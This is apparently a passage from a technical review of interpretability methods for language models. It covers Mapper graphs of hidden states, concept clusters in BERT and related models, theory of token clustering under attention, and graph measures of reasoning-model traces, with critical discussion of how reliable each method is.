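*Explainable Mapper* gives GPT-4o the sentences in a node, with one word marked in each, and requests a summary of how the marked words are used in at most 50 words, plus three keywords. It then checks the summary in the following steps:

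1. GPT-4o writes five new versions of each sentence. Each version either changes one word of the context or rephrases the sentence, and the marked word stays the same. For example, "The weather today is perfect for a picnic" becomes "The weather today is excellent for a picnic".
2. The model under study processes the new sentences and produces a new vector for each marked word.
3. The program keeps a new sentence if its vector is close enough to the node. Its average distance to the node's original members must be smaller than the average distance between those members.
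4. GPT-4o summarizes the new sentences with the same instructions as before.
5. A small language model turns both summaries into vectors, and their cosine similarity is the consistency score.

A high score means that the description changed little when the sentences were slightly reworded, but Yan and colleagues stress that it does not mean the description is correct. GPT-4o receives nearly the same sentences twice, with the same instructions, so it will probably repeat any mistake. Vague descriptions also score well. "Words in an economic context" would fit a large share of the nodes in a corpus about countries and their economies, and it would still fit after a few words changed.

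One expert ran into this problem while comparing two components that contained the word "resource". GPT-4o described one as being about "abundance or lack" and the other as being about "scarcity", with a consistency score of 0.92. The expert saw no difference between lack and scarcity and considered the score misleading. Another expert wanted a reference point for a good score. Descriptions of unrelated nodes may also score fairly high, since the instructions produce short, similarly worded summaries.

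Step 3 also discards useful evidence. If a node represents "since" in its sense of time, a sentence that uses the other meaning should land outside it. The sentences that leave the node could show where its boundary lies, but the consistency score ignores them.

The trajectory feature does use such changes. GPT-4o turns a sentence from one node into a sentence from another through a series of small edits, and the program finds the nearest node or edge after each edit. In a trajectory for "about", the word moved from one component to another when GPT-4o replaced "20 minutes" with "the car repair", and to a third when it replaced "some thoughts" with "doubts". This links the position of a hidden state to a specific change in its context. However, some edits change several words at once, and a different series of edits can follow a different path through the graph. Yan and colleagues describe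 the feature as exploratory.

Another weakness of path descriptions is that they impose an order, although Mapper edges have no direction. GPT-4o is asked how usage "evolves across clusters of sentences over time" along a path. For the "since" path, it wrote that the word begins with its time sense and shifts toward reasons, while Yan and colleagues also describe the path in the opposite direction. Both descriptions fit the graph, but neither is evidence that the model under study moves from one meaning to the other.

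Six experts, all new to Mapper, tried the system in 90-minute sessions. They used GPT-4o's descriptions in 26 cases, accepting 19, rejecting three, remaining undecided about two and giving no clear verdict on the other two. A table in Yan and colleagues' supplement also records whether the expert had an idea of the answer beforehand. Experts with a specific idea accepted the description in four of seven cases, while those with a general idea or none accepted it in 15 of 19. The numbers are too small to settle anything, but they fit the familiar worry that people accept a plausible explanation more readily when they have nothing to compare it with.

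The method does not yet extend to GPT-style models, which now dominate the field. Building a Mapper graph of such a model poses no special difficulty, but the test would have to alter only the words before a token, because later words cannot affect its hidden state.

### When annotators disagree

Rair and colleagues, who are outside the Utah group, studied how a model represents texts that people disagree about. They used 10,753 tweets, each labeled as offensive or inoffensive by five people, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, to predict the majority label. For each test tweet, they took the final-layer vector of a special token at the start, which the classifier uses to make its prediction.

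They built graphs with six lenses, including vector length, the first principal component and two random projections. Each graph had 40 intervals with 30% overlap. They then counted the components in which at least 90% of members shared a label. Purity here means the share of the most common label, so a node with nine offensive tweets and one inoffensive tweet has a purity of 0.9. Rathore and colleagues' formula would give the same node a purity of 0.53, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.

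| Annotators who agreed | Components pure in the model's prediction | Components pure in the annotators' majority label | Components where the two majorities match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 98.0% | 31.5% | 77.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 98.0% | 54.8% | 94.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 99.5% | 81.8% | 97.1% |

Rair and colleagues conclude that the model makes confident predictions even for ambiguous tweets and seems to classify whole regions instead of individual tweets. The 98% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the classifier computes its prediction from the same vectors that form the graph, and nearby vectors nearly always receive the same prediction. Almost any classifier would produce pure components at this point in the network, whether or not its confidence was justified.

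The decline in the third column is partly due to lower accuracy. BERT-Base, another model trained on these tweets, was right 93% of the time when all five annotators agreed but only 61% of the time when three did. The balance of labels also contributes, since only 21% of the unanimous test tweets were offensive, compared with 45% of the most disputed ones. Two unanimous tweets picked at random would have the same label 67% of the time, and two disputed ones about 50%, so even random groups would be purer in the unanimous set.

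Unlike the accuracy figures, the graph shows where a model's errors lie relative to its correct answers. The low purity for disputed tweets shows that many of the errors share components with correct answers, so the model's final vectors give little indication of which tweets it has misclassified. If the errors had formed their own components, those components would have been pure in both the annotators' label and the prediction, and the two would have disagreed.

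The comparison with the model before fine-tuning is also sound, because both versions received the same tweets. Purity rose at every level of agreement, but least for the disputed tweets. Other models of the same type gave similar results.

### Matching two graphs

Comparing Mapper graphs by eye is unreliable because the drawing program decides where the nodes go, so two drawings of the same graph can look quite different. *TopoAlign* instead compares graphs by the inputs in their nodes. It requires two graphs built from the same inputs, and it links a node in one to a node in the other if they share any inputs, with a stronger link if they share a larger proportion. Since the method never compares the vectors, the two models can have hidden states of different sizes.

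An algorithm then divides the combined graph into regions and labels each one. A component in one graph may match a single component in the other, split into several, merge with others, correspond in a more complex way, or have no counterpart.

The developers fine-tuned BERT on a set of 4,872 words, mostly prepositions, and compared Mapper graphs of its final layer after two and six passes through the data. After two passes, one component mixed two uses of "like", as in "it seems like it's healthier" and "I felt like I was in heaven", and the model's accuracy on the examples in it was 64.5%. After six passes, the two uses were in separate components and accuracy was 100%. Another component split in three even though all its words had the same role, which the developers read as a possible sign of overfitting.

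In BERT's Mapper graphs, most components in layer 3 contained a single word, whatever its role. By layer 7, most components corresponded to one role, though each role had several components. Many of these had merged by layer 12. BERT-Tiny still mixed three uses of "like" after fine-tuning. On a group of examples that BERT always got right, BERT-Tiny got 58% right.

*TopoAlign* also compares images with text in CLIP, a model that represents both in one space. It found 24 matching regions using 5,000 images and their captions. In one region, images of a woman with a fire hydrant were grouped with images of women, but their captions were grouped with captions about fire hydrants. A similarity score for the two sets of vectors would not have revealed that difference.

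The matching has its own settings, which also affect the result. With the defaults, it divided one component of the earlier BERT graph into seven regions. When the developers gave more weight to the connections inside that graph, the seven regions merged into one. They present the regions as starting points for investigation and say there may be no single best match.

### How much depends on the settings?

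Small changes to the settings can change basic results, such as the number of groups. In the six-number example, raising the joining distance from 0.3 to 0.75 reduces the graph from three components to one.

How clearly a Mapper graph separates groups can depend on the number of intervals used to build it. Yan and colleagues built three graphs of the final layer of BERT after fine-tuning it on preposition roles. With 20 intervals, the roles "SocialRel", "Originator" and "Agent" shared a component. With 50, "Originator" was separate, and with 80, all three were almost completely separate. Using more intervals makes each slice narrower, which leaves fewer vectors to bridge the gaps between clusters, so we should expect some separation whatever the model has learned.

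Rair and colleagues found that using more than 50 intervals broke their graphs into fragments, while using fewer than 30 hid detail. They chose 40 after looking at the results. The choice of lens affected some findings more than others. The share of components with pure predictions varied by only about two percentage points across the six lenses, including the random ones. For the disputed tweets, however, the share of components where the two majorities matched had a standard deviation of 20.5 points.

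Intervals of equal length work as poorly for uneven data in Mapper graphs as they do in grids. In *TopoAct*'s graphs of an image classifier, some clusters had thousands of vectors and others only a handful. *TopoAct* suggests giving each interval about the same number of vectors. A rare use of a word can also disappear from the graph if DBSCAN treats it as noise.

*TopoAct* warns that users with this freedom may "simply tune the parameters until they see what they want to see". Its own BERT examples use 80 or 100 intervals, 30% or 40% overlap, and Euclidean or cosine distance. Each example may be genuine, but a reader cannot tell how many other settings would have shown the same branch.

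Loops are especially doubtful. Suppose a solid band of vectors has a small gap in one slice. DBSCAN splits that slice into a left and a right cluster, both of which share vectors with the slices above and below, so the graph has a loop around a gap that may be due to chance. Large overlaps also create loops. When intervals overlap by more than half, a vector can lie in three slices, and its three nodes form a triangle. *TopoAct* interprets loops in image classifiers, such as a ring of clusters for the fur, ears and noses of dogs and foxes, but Yan and colleagues leave loops out of their analysis because earlier work showed that small ones can be artifacts.

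One reply to these objections is to build graphs at several scales and trust the structures that persist across them. A division that appears with 20, 50 and 80 intervals is better supported than one that appears only with 80. This check is sensible but covers only the settings that someone varies, so a structure could appear at every number of intervals and still depend on the choice of lens.

Choosing the settings automatically would remove much of the temptation to adjust them. The tools already do this for DBSCAN's radius by sorting the vectors by distance to a near neighbor, plotting the distances, and placing the radius where the curve bends. For the layers of one image classifier in *TopoAct*, this gave radii from 260 to 1,750, so a single fixed value would have suited few of them. The number of intervals and the overlap are harder to choose automatically. A statistical method exists,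 but it assumes that the vectors are a large enough sample from a well-behaved distribution, which *TopoAct* could not verify for its 300,000 vectors.

Comparing conditions is the most convincing reply to the objection that a Mapper graph depends on its settings. Rair and colleagues advise readers to interpret the patterns as relative, such as a trend across training conditions, and not as fixed facts about the geometry. If the same settings give a tangled graph before fine-tuning and separate chains afterwards, the settings alone cannot explain the change. They can still exaggerate it, because fine-tuning may spread the vectors out, and a fixed radius would then link fewer of them even if their arrangement were the same. Choosing a new radius for each graph reduces this effect, but then the settings are no longer all constant.

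### Software

KeplerMapper, a Python library, is the usual starting point. It accepts any lens and clustering algorithm and returns the graph as data for further measurement. Rair and colleagues combined it with NetworkX, a general library for analyzing graphs. The other tools rely more on visual interfaces, and some are research prototypes built around particular datasets.

| Tool | Type | Main use |
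|---|---|---|
| KeplerMapper | Python library | Building graphs in code, with any lens and many different settings |
| pyBallMapper | Python library | Building ball Mapper graphs |
| Mapper Interactive | Visual toolbox | Changing settings, redrawing the graph, and selecting nodes, paths or components |
| *TopoBERT* | Research workspace | Following a model through fine-tuning and locating new examples |
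| *Explainable Mapper* | Research workspace | Drafting and checking descriptions of nodes, edges, paths and components |
| *TopoAlign* | Research workspace | Matching two graphs of the same inputs |

KeplerMapper is the best choice for a study that must report results over many settings, since a script can build and measure hundreds of graphs. Mapper Interactive suits a first look at unfamiliar data, and *TopoBERT* also uses its parallel code for computation. The workspaces make it faster to read the sentences behind a graph, but they also make it easy to stop at the first appealing picture. The drawings can also mislead users. One expert who tried *TopoAlign* assumed that nodes close together on the screen were close in the model, but only the edges show that.

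Building Mapper graphs is rarely too slow at the scale of these studies. Yan and colleagues report that a graph of 4,282 vectors took about 0.2 seconds on a laptop and one of 27,504 took about 2 seconds. *TopoAct*'s graphs of 300,000 vectors took 15 to 30 minutes each on servers with at least 128 processor cores. Describing the graphs takes longer than building them. GPT-4o took just over three seconds to describe and check one node, so covering every node and component in an average layer of the Factbook data, one after another, would take more than an hour.

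## Do clusters of hidden states correspond to concepts?

Many clusters of hidden states match categories that people recognize, such as places in Germany or sums of money. Showing that the model uses those categories is much harder. Words can also cluster together because they share a spelling or a position in the sentence, and a person reading the words in a cluster may then see a theme that the model does not use in its calculations.

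Researchers also define "concept" in different ways. Dalvi and colleagues count a cluster as a concept only if a person can find a relation between its words. Yu and colleagues define a latent concept as a group of tokens together with their average vector, so a group can be a concept even if no one can interpret it.

### A thousand clusters from BERT

The usual approach dates from 2022, when Dalvi and colleagues used Ward's method to group BERT's hidden states for news text into 1,000 clusters per layer. Three annotators used word clouds and the sentences the words came from to judge 279 of the last layer's clusters and whether sibling clusters could be merged.

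Annotators judged 87% of the clusters meaningful and gave each of these one or more labels that ran from general to specific, such as semantic, entertainment, sport and ice hockey. Of the 174 labels they created, 152 describe meaning, 11 describe surface features such as hyphens, 10 describe grammatical form and one describes position in the sentence.

Some clusters are finer than standard grammatical categories. One contained decimal numbers used in percentages, and its sibling contained decimals used in amounts of money. A part-of-speech tagger would label them all as numbers. Another cluster combined women's roles, such as "Moms" and "Granny", with jobs such as "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff. Dalvi and colleagues interpret this as a gender bias that BERT learned from its training data. Another possible explanation is that the word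 resembles "housekeeper", which was also in the cluster.

The large share of semantic labels partly reflects the instructions, which told annotators to consider meaning first, syntax second and other properties last. The agreement scores are also inflated because they compare each annotator with the final labels, which came from the annotators' own answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for whether a cluster was meaningful and 0.64 for whether a merged cluster would be. Agreement between any two annotators was probably lower.

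To compare layers without more hand labeling, Dalvi and colleagues tagged the words automatically and counted a match when 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same tag. In the last layer, 30% of clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capitalization. When they used nine broad parts of speech instead of the full set, the share of clusters matching a part of speech rose to 50%. Such matches would rarely occur by chance, since the average cluster had 210 members.

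Clusters based on shared letter sequences were most common in the embedding layer and became rarer in later layers. Grammatical categories were rare in the lower layers and common in the middle and upper ones. Matches with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, were most frequent in the embedding layer and fell after the middle layers. Clusters with a clear theme, such as family relations, can therefore appear before BERT has used much of the context. This does not fit Dalvi and colleagues' summary of the trend as a move from shallow word features to semantic relations. RoBERTa and XLNet, two related models, showed similar trends overall.

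*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to models of program code, with k-means in place of Ward's method. Annotators labeled 500 clusters using lists of tokens and examples of code.

### Explaining a single prediction

Clusters describe a whole dataset, but users often want to know why a model gave one particular answer. LACOAT, the method in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, uses clusters for this purpose in four steps:

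1. It clusters hidden states from the training text with Ward's method, into 400 or 600 groups depending on the task.
2. For a new input, it estimates how much each token contributed to the prediction. The technique, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient of the output along a path from an all-zero vector to the token's actual vector. LACOAT keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total.
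3. A classifier assigns the hidden state of each of these tokens to a cluster.
4. ChatGPT compares the input with the cluster's words or sentences and describes what they have in common.

For tasks that classify whole sentences, LACOAT also clusters the special token that represents the sentence, so some clusters consist of sentences. In one example, RoBERTa classified a movie review as negative. The most important token at the embedding layer belonged to a cluster of comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative. At layer 6, the cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs, and at layer 12 it contained other reviews.

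In BERT's last layer, the classifier in the third step chose the right cluster for only 68% of held-out examples in the sentiment task, but its top five guesses included the right one for 94%.

Four people judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions, 28 correct and 22 incorrect. They considered the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's written description helped in only 17 cases, covering 16 of the 28 correct predictions and one of the 22 incorrect ones.

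### Groups learned across layers

Because adjacent layers repeat much of the same information, Garg and colleagues trained their codebook to help predict a later layer from an earlier one. For BERT and RoBERTa, the codebook had 400 codes and helped predict layer 12 from layer 8. Tokens that share a code form a concept.

Garg and colleagues compared these codes with LACOAT's clusters in a blind test. For each of 19 sentences from movie reviews, they made a word cloud from the group that contained the sentence's most important token. Fourteen people saw only the word clouds and guessed whether the model had classified each sentence as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model 78% of the time with codes and 54% with clusters, while random guessing would match about half the time.

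With clusters, the participants still agreed moderately well (kappa of 0.59), but the interpretation they shared often did not reveal the model's prediction. This may be partly because the model had misclassified about half of the chosen sentences. A word cloud that conveyed a sentence's true sentiment would therefore match the model's prediction only about half the time.

Four language models also rated how well each group supported the prediction, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The codes averaged 1.89 and the clusters 1.68, both below the "fair" rating of 2.

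### Task identity and arithmetic

Clusters can also reflect the task a model has to perform. In *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, Wu and Varshney (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on artificial instructions. Each task was a random mapping from input tokens to output tokens, and its instructions were strings of symbols that followed fixed patterns. Many tasks had the same inputs, so the model had to use the instruction to find the right output. The training data did not include task labels.

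At regular intervals during training, Wu and Varshney ran k-means on the hidden states of the input tokens and compared the clusters with the tasks. The match improved throughout training and was better in higher layers. Late in training, the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, exceeded 0.9. Similar wording alone cannot explain the result, because instructions that differed in one symbol but belonged to different tasks mostly fell into separate clusters.

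The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Clusters of LLaMA-7B's hidden states reached an F1 score of 0.96, but the task was only to separate three broad categories: knowledge questions, linguistic tasks and translation. Prompts within a category probably share vocabulary, and the score is from the best-performing layer.

Even in the artificial setting, the fact that task accuracy and clustering improved together does not show that the model relies on the clusters. A direct test would be to move a hidden state from one task's cluster to another's and check whether the model then performs the other task.

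In models trained on ordinary text, category structure can weaken after an early peak. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, sorted hidden states into ten broad categories based on the next token and measured how much of the variance the categories explained. In the Pythia models, the share peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to 5 to 7% by the middle of training. It then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

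Arithmetic makes interpretations easier to check because anyone can work out the correct intermediate steps. An informal demonstration used a transformer trained to add four-digit numbers. The method was to pick one sum, find the sums with the closest activations at a chosen stage of the model, and look for what they had in common. The groups showed separate stages for selecting and adding the right digits and for handling the carry.

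For example, 1274 + 3518 has a carry from the units column because 4 + 8 = 12. With random digits, this happens 45% of the time. If the 20 nearest sums all had the carry, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because 20 random sums would all have it only about once in 9 million attempts. The neighbors would also need different units digits to suggest that the group represents the carry. If they all ended in 4 and 8, they would all have the carry, but the group might represent the digits instead.

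### Does attention create clusters by itself?

Attention can pull tokens together even if they have no concept in common. In the simplest mathematical model, each token is a vector of length 1, and each layer adds a weighted average of all the tokens:

new xᵢ = normalize(xᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ)

wᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / Σ exp(xᵢ · xₖ)

The weights wᵢⱼ are larger for tokens that point in similar directions. If a text has two tokens at an angle of 60 degrees, each has a weight of 0.62 on itself and 0.38 on the other. The angle between them falls to about 40 degrees after one layer and about 23 after two, and the tokens eventually merge.

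Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues proved in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) that clustering also occurs in more general models that use the same weights at every layer. The tokens approach limits that depend on their starting positions and on the value matrix, which transforms the information that tokens pass to each other. The result applies as the number of layers goes to infinity, so it does not establish how close the tokens would get to these limits in a model with 30 or 40 layers.

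*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) extends the theory to GPT-style attention. With the simplest value matrix, all tokens eventually reach a single point, but they can first remain in several clusters for a very long time. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) describes how tokens can settle between the extreme positions if attention changes fast enough over time.

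*Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) shows that random value matrices can prevent tokens from collapsing completely in very deep transformers. Two tokens can end up pointing in opposite directions.

Tokens appear to cluster less strongly with trained weights than with random ones. Informal experiments compared GPT-2 Large with a copy whose weights were random but matched the trained ones in size. By layer 5 of the random copy, most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the trained model, tokens stayed much farther apart and formed more, smaller clusters. In ALBERT, which applies a single block repeatedly, tokens stayed spread out for the 12 repetitions used in training but began to collapse when the experiment continued past 12.

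*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) offers a possible mechanism. In its simplified model, attention gathers the tokens together in the early layers, and they stay together through the middle layers. Near the end, trained feed-forward blocks can push them apart again because this reduces the prediction error. Only the feed-forward blocks are trained in this model, so it may not describe transformers whose attention is also trained.

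This theory gives little direct support to the idea that clusters are concepts. It concerns tokens within one text, while Dalvi and colleagues clustered words from many texts. If attention simply drew together all the tokens in each passage, clustering a whole corpus would tend to group words by passage, regardless of their meaning.

### From a label to a claim about the model

A cluster's theme can come from the words themselves. BERT's embedding layer already produces many clusters that match WordNet, and later hidden states still contain the original embedding as part of their sum. The theme of a last-layer cluster may therefore come from the original embeddings. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators labeled only last-layer clusters, so there is no embedding-layer figure to compare with their 87%.

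Position can also produce clusters. In BERT's last layer, 35 of the 1,000 clusters consisted almost entirely of words that began a sentence. If those words were also names, a reader might label the cluster "people" and miss the effect of position. Word frequency could have a similar effect, since common and rare words may occupy different regions. Dalvi and colleagues limited this problem by using only moderately rare words.

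People can also find themes where there are none. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), annotators read the sentences that most strongly activated particular directions in BERT. They often disagreed about whether a set of sentences had a pattern, and some found far more patterns than others. The patterns also changed with the dataset. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The 2021 study did find some directions that kept their meaning across datasets, which is a reason to test interpretations on new text rather than reject them all.

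Language models have the same weakness as annotators. When LACOAT's prompt included the label the model had predicted, ChatGPT explained how the input and the cluster supported that label even if it was wrong. A useful control would mix real clusters with random lists of words without telling annotators which were which. If they called half of the random lists meaningful, 87% for real clusters would be much weaker evidence that they correspond to concepts.

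A label may accurately describe the words in a cluster but name a property that the model doesn't use. One of Dalvi and colleagues' clusters has four labels: title case, first word of the sentence, proper noun and person. BERT might use the capital letter for one prediction and the fact that the word names a person for another, or it might use only some of these properties, and the cluster alone doesn't show which is true.

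Clustering can also miss a property that the model uses. Suppose each hidden state has two independent yes-or-no properties. One moves the vector 3 units up or down, and the other moves it 1 unit left or right. With two clusters, k-means separates up from down because that split leaves an average squared error of 1, while separating left from right would leave 9. Cluster membership then gives no information about the left-right property, even if the model's answer depends on it.

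More clusters would solve this small example but not the general problem. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties have more than a million combinations, far more than 1,000 clusters can represent. Superposition is the idea that models store many properties in one vector as overlapping directions.

Abrahao's measurements suggest that categories leave out most of the variance in hidden states. In 13 of the 14 models, the ten categories accounted for 4 to 12% of the variance in a late layer. Differences between contexts that led to the same next token accounted for 79 to 91%, which no grouping of next tokens could capture. Clusters of individual hidden states could capture some of it, but a short label such as "money" would still describe only a little of what each vector contains.

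### What happens when a concept is removed?

Defenders of concept clusters can answer some of these objections. Garg and colleagues found that the same word often received different codes in different contexts, which word identity cannot explain. In a negative movie review, "entertainment" received a code with 91% of its occurrences in negative reviews. In a positive review, it received a code with 97% of its occurrences in positive reviews. The blind test also suggests that people can learn something about a model's decision from its codes, though the sample was only 19 sentences.

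Removal experiments provide more direct evidence because they alter the vectors. In the LACOAT experiments on RoBERTa, subtracting the average vector of the most important cluster from the sentence's final vector changed 44% of predictions about movie reviews and reduced accuracy from 96% to 56%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed only 0.1% of predictions. Results were similar for toxic comments, but subtracting the cluster average changed only 9% of predictions about whether one sentence follows from another.

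The contrast with random vectors is less informative than it seems. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the clusters for the review task were almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative. The average of such a cluster may be very close to the sentence's own vector, so subtracting it could leave almost nothing. A classifier that gave every review the same answer would be right about half the time, which is near the observed 56%. Subtracting a random vector would leave the original information in place because the vector points in an unrelated direction.

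Garg and colleagues used a more selective method. For a sentence vector x and a concept vector c, they calculated

x′ = x − (x · c / ‖c‖²) c

which removes only the part of x that lies along c. They then tested a small classifier, called a probe, that they had trained to predict the correct label from unaltered sentence vectors. Across 12 combinations of model and task, removing a code reduced the probe's accuracy more than removing a cluster did in eight. Clusters had the larger effect in the other four, including all three tests with Llama-2-7B.

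They also ran a better control, in which they removed a code that the system had assigned to other tokens. The table gives the probe's accuracy for the nine combinations they tested this way.

| Model and task | Nothing removed | Most important code removed | Another code removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, movie reviews | 87.8% | 5.9% | 62.0% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 91.2% | 61.3% | 88.9% | 91.2% |
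| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8% | 9.9% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| BERT, movie reviews | 82.5% | 53.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| BERT, toxic comments | 90.0% | 73.7% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| BERT, news topics | 74.6% | 64.9% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, movie reviews | 87.3% | 61.1% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, toxic comments | 83.1% | 58.1% | 65.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, news topics | 88.8% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 88.8% |

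Removing the most important code had a larger effect than removing another code in eight of the nine cases, so the choice of concept matters. But removing the other code often did considerable damage too. For Qwen's movie reviews, it caused a drop about two-thirds as large. One likely reason is that hidden states share a common direction. If a sentence vector and a code have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing the code's direction removes 64% of the vector's squared length. Removing a random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would typically remove about 0.1%. The control also favored codes far from the most important one, so removing a typical code might do even more damage.

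RoBERTa's 5.9% accuracy on movie reviews is too low to result from missing information, because a probe with no information would choose correctly between two answers about half the time. A probe that is wrong 94% of the time still receives vectors that separate positive from negative reviews, but it assigns them the opposite labels. The method may cause this by removing different codes from positive and negative reviews, which can move each group to the wrong side of the probe's boundary.

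The probe is also separate from the model, so its errors do not show that the model's own output would change. LACOAT's test used the model's own classifier, but it altered the vector only after the last layer. Neither experiment shows that a concept in a middle layer affects later processing.

A more demanding test would replace one concept with another in a middle layer and then run the remaining layers, as Zahedi and colleagues did when they swapped *Texas* for *California*. BERT's two clusters of decimal numbers would suit this test. If BERT uses the distinction between money and percentages, moving a number's hidden state from the money cluster to the percentage cluster should make "percent" more likely and "million" less likely to fill a blank after the number.

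## Do reasoning models leave distinctive graphs?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of steps, called a trace, before it answers. In the main study of reasoning models' hidden states, graphs from a reasoning model had more cycles and larger diameters than graphs from its base model, the same model before that training. However, graphs of longer traces tend to have more cycles and larger diameters anyway, and the study did not compare traces of equal length.

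### Reasoning as a walk through a graph

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models* to test an idea about how models learn to reason. Texts connect one concept to the next, and together these connections form a graph. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns from many walks through this graph and combines them to reach conclusions no single text contained.

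They first tested the idea on databases of facts such as "A is the son of B". They trained small transformers on random walks, in which each fact begins where the last one ended, and then tested the models on missing facts, such as "A is the grandchild of C". Accuracy rose sharply when the maximum length of a walk increased from one fact to five, but in most databases it fell slightly once the walks became too long.

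Written solutions to math problems come with no such graph, so Wang and colleagues built one from hidden states. Their vector for step j is

s(j) = average of the final-layer hidden states of the question and steps 1 to j

They grouped these vectors with k-means, usually into 100 nodes, and used the graph to splice together new training examples. The procedure starts at a random node, picks a step in that node, and copies a short run of steps from the same solution. It then picks another step from the last copied step's node, often from a different solution, and continues from there.

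Four models with 2 to 13 billion parameters were trained on the spliced solutions and then on ordinary ones. Accuracy improved on all five reasoning datasets compared with the same amount of training on ordinary solutions alone, and each model's average gain was between 2.0 and 2.9 percentage points.

The gain depended heavily on the number of nodes. For Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on three math datasets was 36.7% without the graph, 37.3% with 10 nodes, 39.6% with 100 and 36.7% with 200. This comparison used the same test questions as the main results, so the advantage of 100 nodes may be partly luck. Splicing solutions at randomly chosen steps would be a useful control to test whether the clusters matter.

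These vectors change slowly because each average includes every token so far. Suppose a question has 60 tokens and each step has 30. After ten steps, the average covers 360 tokens, 330 of which were also in the previous average, so the vector moves only one-twelfth of the way from the previous average toward the mean of the new step. The vector can represent progress through a solution, but it would rarely return to an earlier node.

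### Before and after distillation

Minegishi and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each line separately, so two multiplications can share one of the graph's 200 nodes even if they are 50 lines apart. This made revisits much easier to find.

The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B, a general model from Alibaba, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. DeepSeek used distillation, training the Qwen model on solutions from R1, DeepSeek's own, much larger reasoning model. The questions came from three datasets of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 (harder problems), and AIME 2024 (30 questions from a US competition for strong high school students).

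In all three datasets and at every layer tested, more of the reasoning model's graphs contained at least one cycle. The share was higher on harder datasets. The reasoning model averaged about five cycles per solution, counted as revisits to a single node. Its graphs also had larger diameters, and their small-world index was about six times as high.

Minegishi and colleagues interpret the cycles as rechecking, including the "aha moments" in which a model writes "Wait" and revises its work. They interpret a large diameter as broad exploration and suggest that tightly connected neighborhoods of nodes help the model recover from mistakes.

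On GSM8K, the reasoning model had cycles in more of its graphs than the base model with 50, 100 or 200 clusters, so the number of clusters does not explain the difference. But each model has its own set of clusters, so a node in one model's graph may cover a broader range of steps than a node in the other's. The diameters also depend on the scale of each model's activations. The small-world index is zero for any graph without a triangle, so the sixfold difference may arise mostly because the base model's graphs seldom contain one.

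Huang and colleagues also linked small-world structure to reasoning, but in a different kind of graph, where the nodes are attention heads. They found a higher small-world index in models that did better on a reasoning test. Each model has a fixed number of heads, so a longer answer does not add nodes. The index and performance also rose together as Pythia-6.9B trained, but many other properties of a model change during training.

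### Larger models and better training data

If cycles and exploration contribute to reasoning ability, stronger models should show more of both. Minegishi and colleagues tested this on AIME 2024 with distilled models of different sizes. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy, the most cycles per solution and the largest graph diameters.

The 14-billion-parameter model was an exception on one measure. All of its graphs contained a cycle, a slightly higher share than for the more accurate 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers read the outputs and found that the smaller model sometimes switched between languages and repeated itself, which they call language mixing. They conclude that some cycles do not help.

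This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for using cycles as a sign of ability. A return to an earlier node looks the same in the graph whether the model is correcting a mistake or repeating a sentence in another language, so someone has to read the text to tell the difference. The gap between the two models may also be due to chance, since each of the 30 questions changes the share by 3.3 percentage points.

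The second test used s1, a set of 1,000 worked solutions for training models to reason. Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two versions of it. The s1 developers report higher accuracy with the newer version, 1.1, than with the original: 94.4% versus 92.6% on MATH500, and 56.7% versus 50.0% on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so its scores correspond to 17 and 15 correct answers.

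Training on version 1.1 also produced larger average diameters at every layer measured, and the diameters generally grew as training continued. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such measures to select training data. This would be useful because the usual criteria, such as quality and diversity, are hard to quantify. But two versions of one dataset are too few to establish a rule, and version 1.1 could have increased diameters by teaching the model to write more or by changing the scale of its activations.

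Without any fine-tuning, the same Qwen model produced graphs with larger diameters and more cycles on prompts from s1 than on prompts from LIMO, another small reasoning dataset. Since the model was identical, the difference must come from the prompts. Harder questions that require longer solutions could cause it even if neither dataset were better for training.

### How many cycles would chance produce?

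If each step of a trace moved at random to one of the other 199 nodes, the probability of at least one revisit in n steps would be

P = 1 − (198/199) × (197/199) × … × ((201 − n)/199)

The formula excludes immediate repetitions, as Minegishi and colleagues do.

| Steps in the trace | Probability of at least one revisit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.8% |
| 100 | More than 99.99% |

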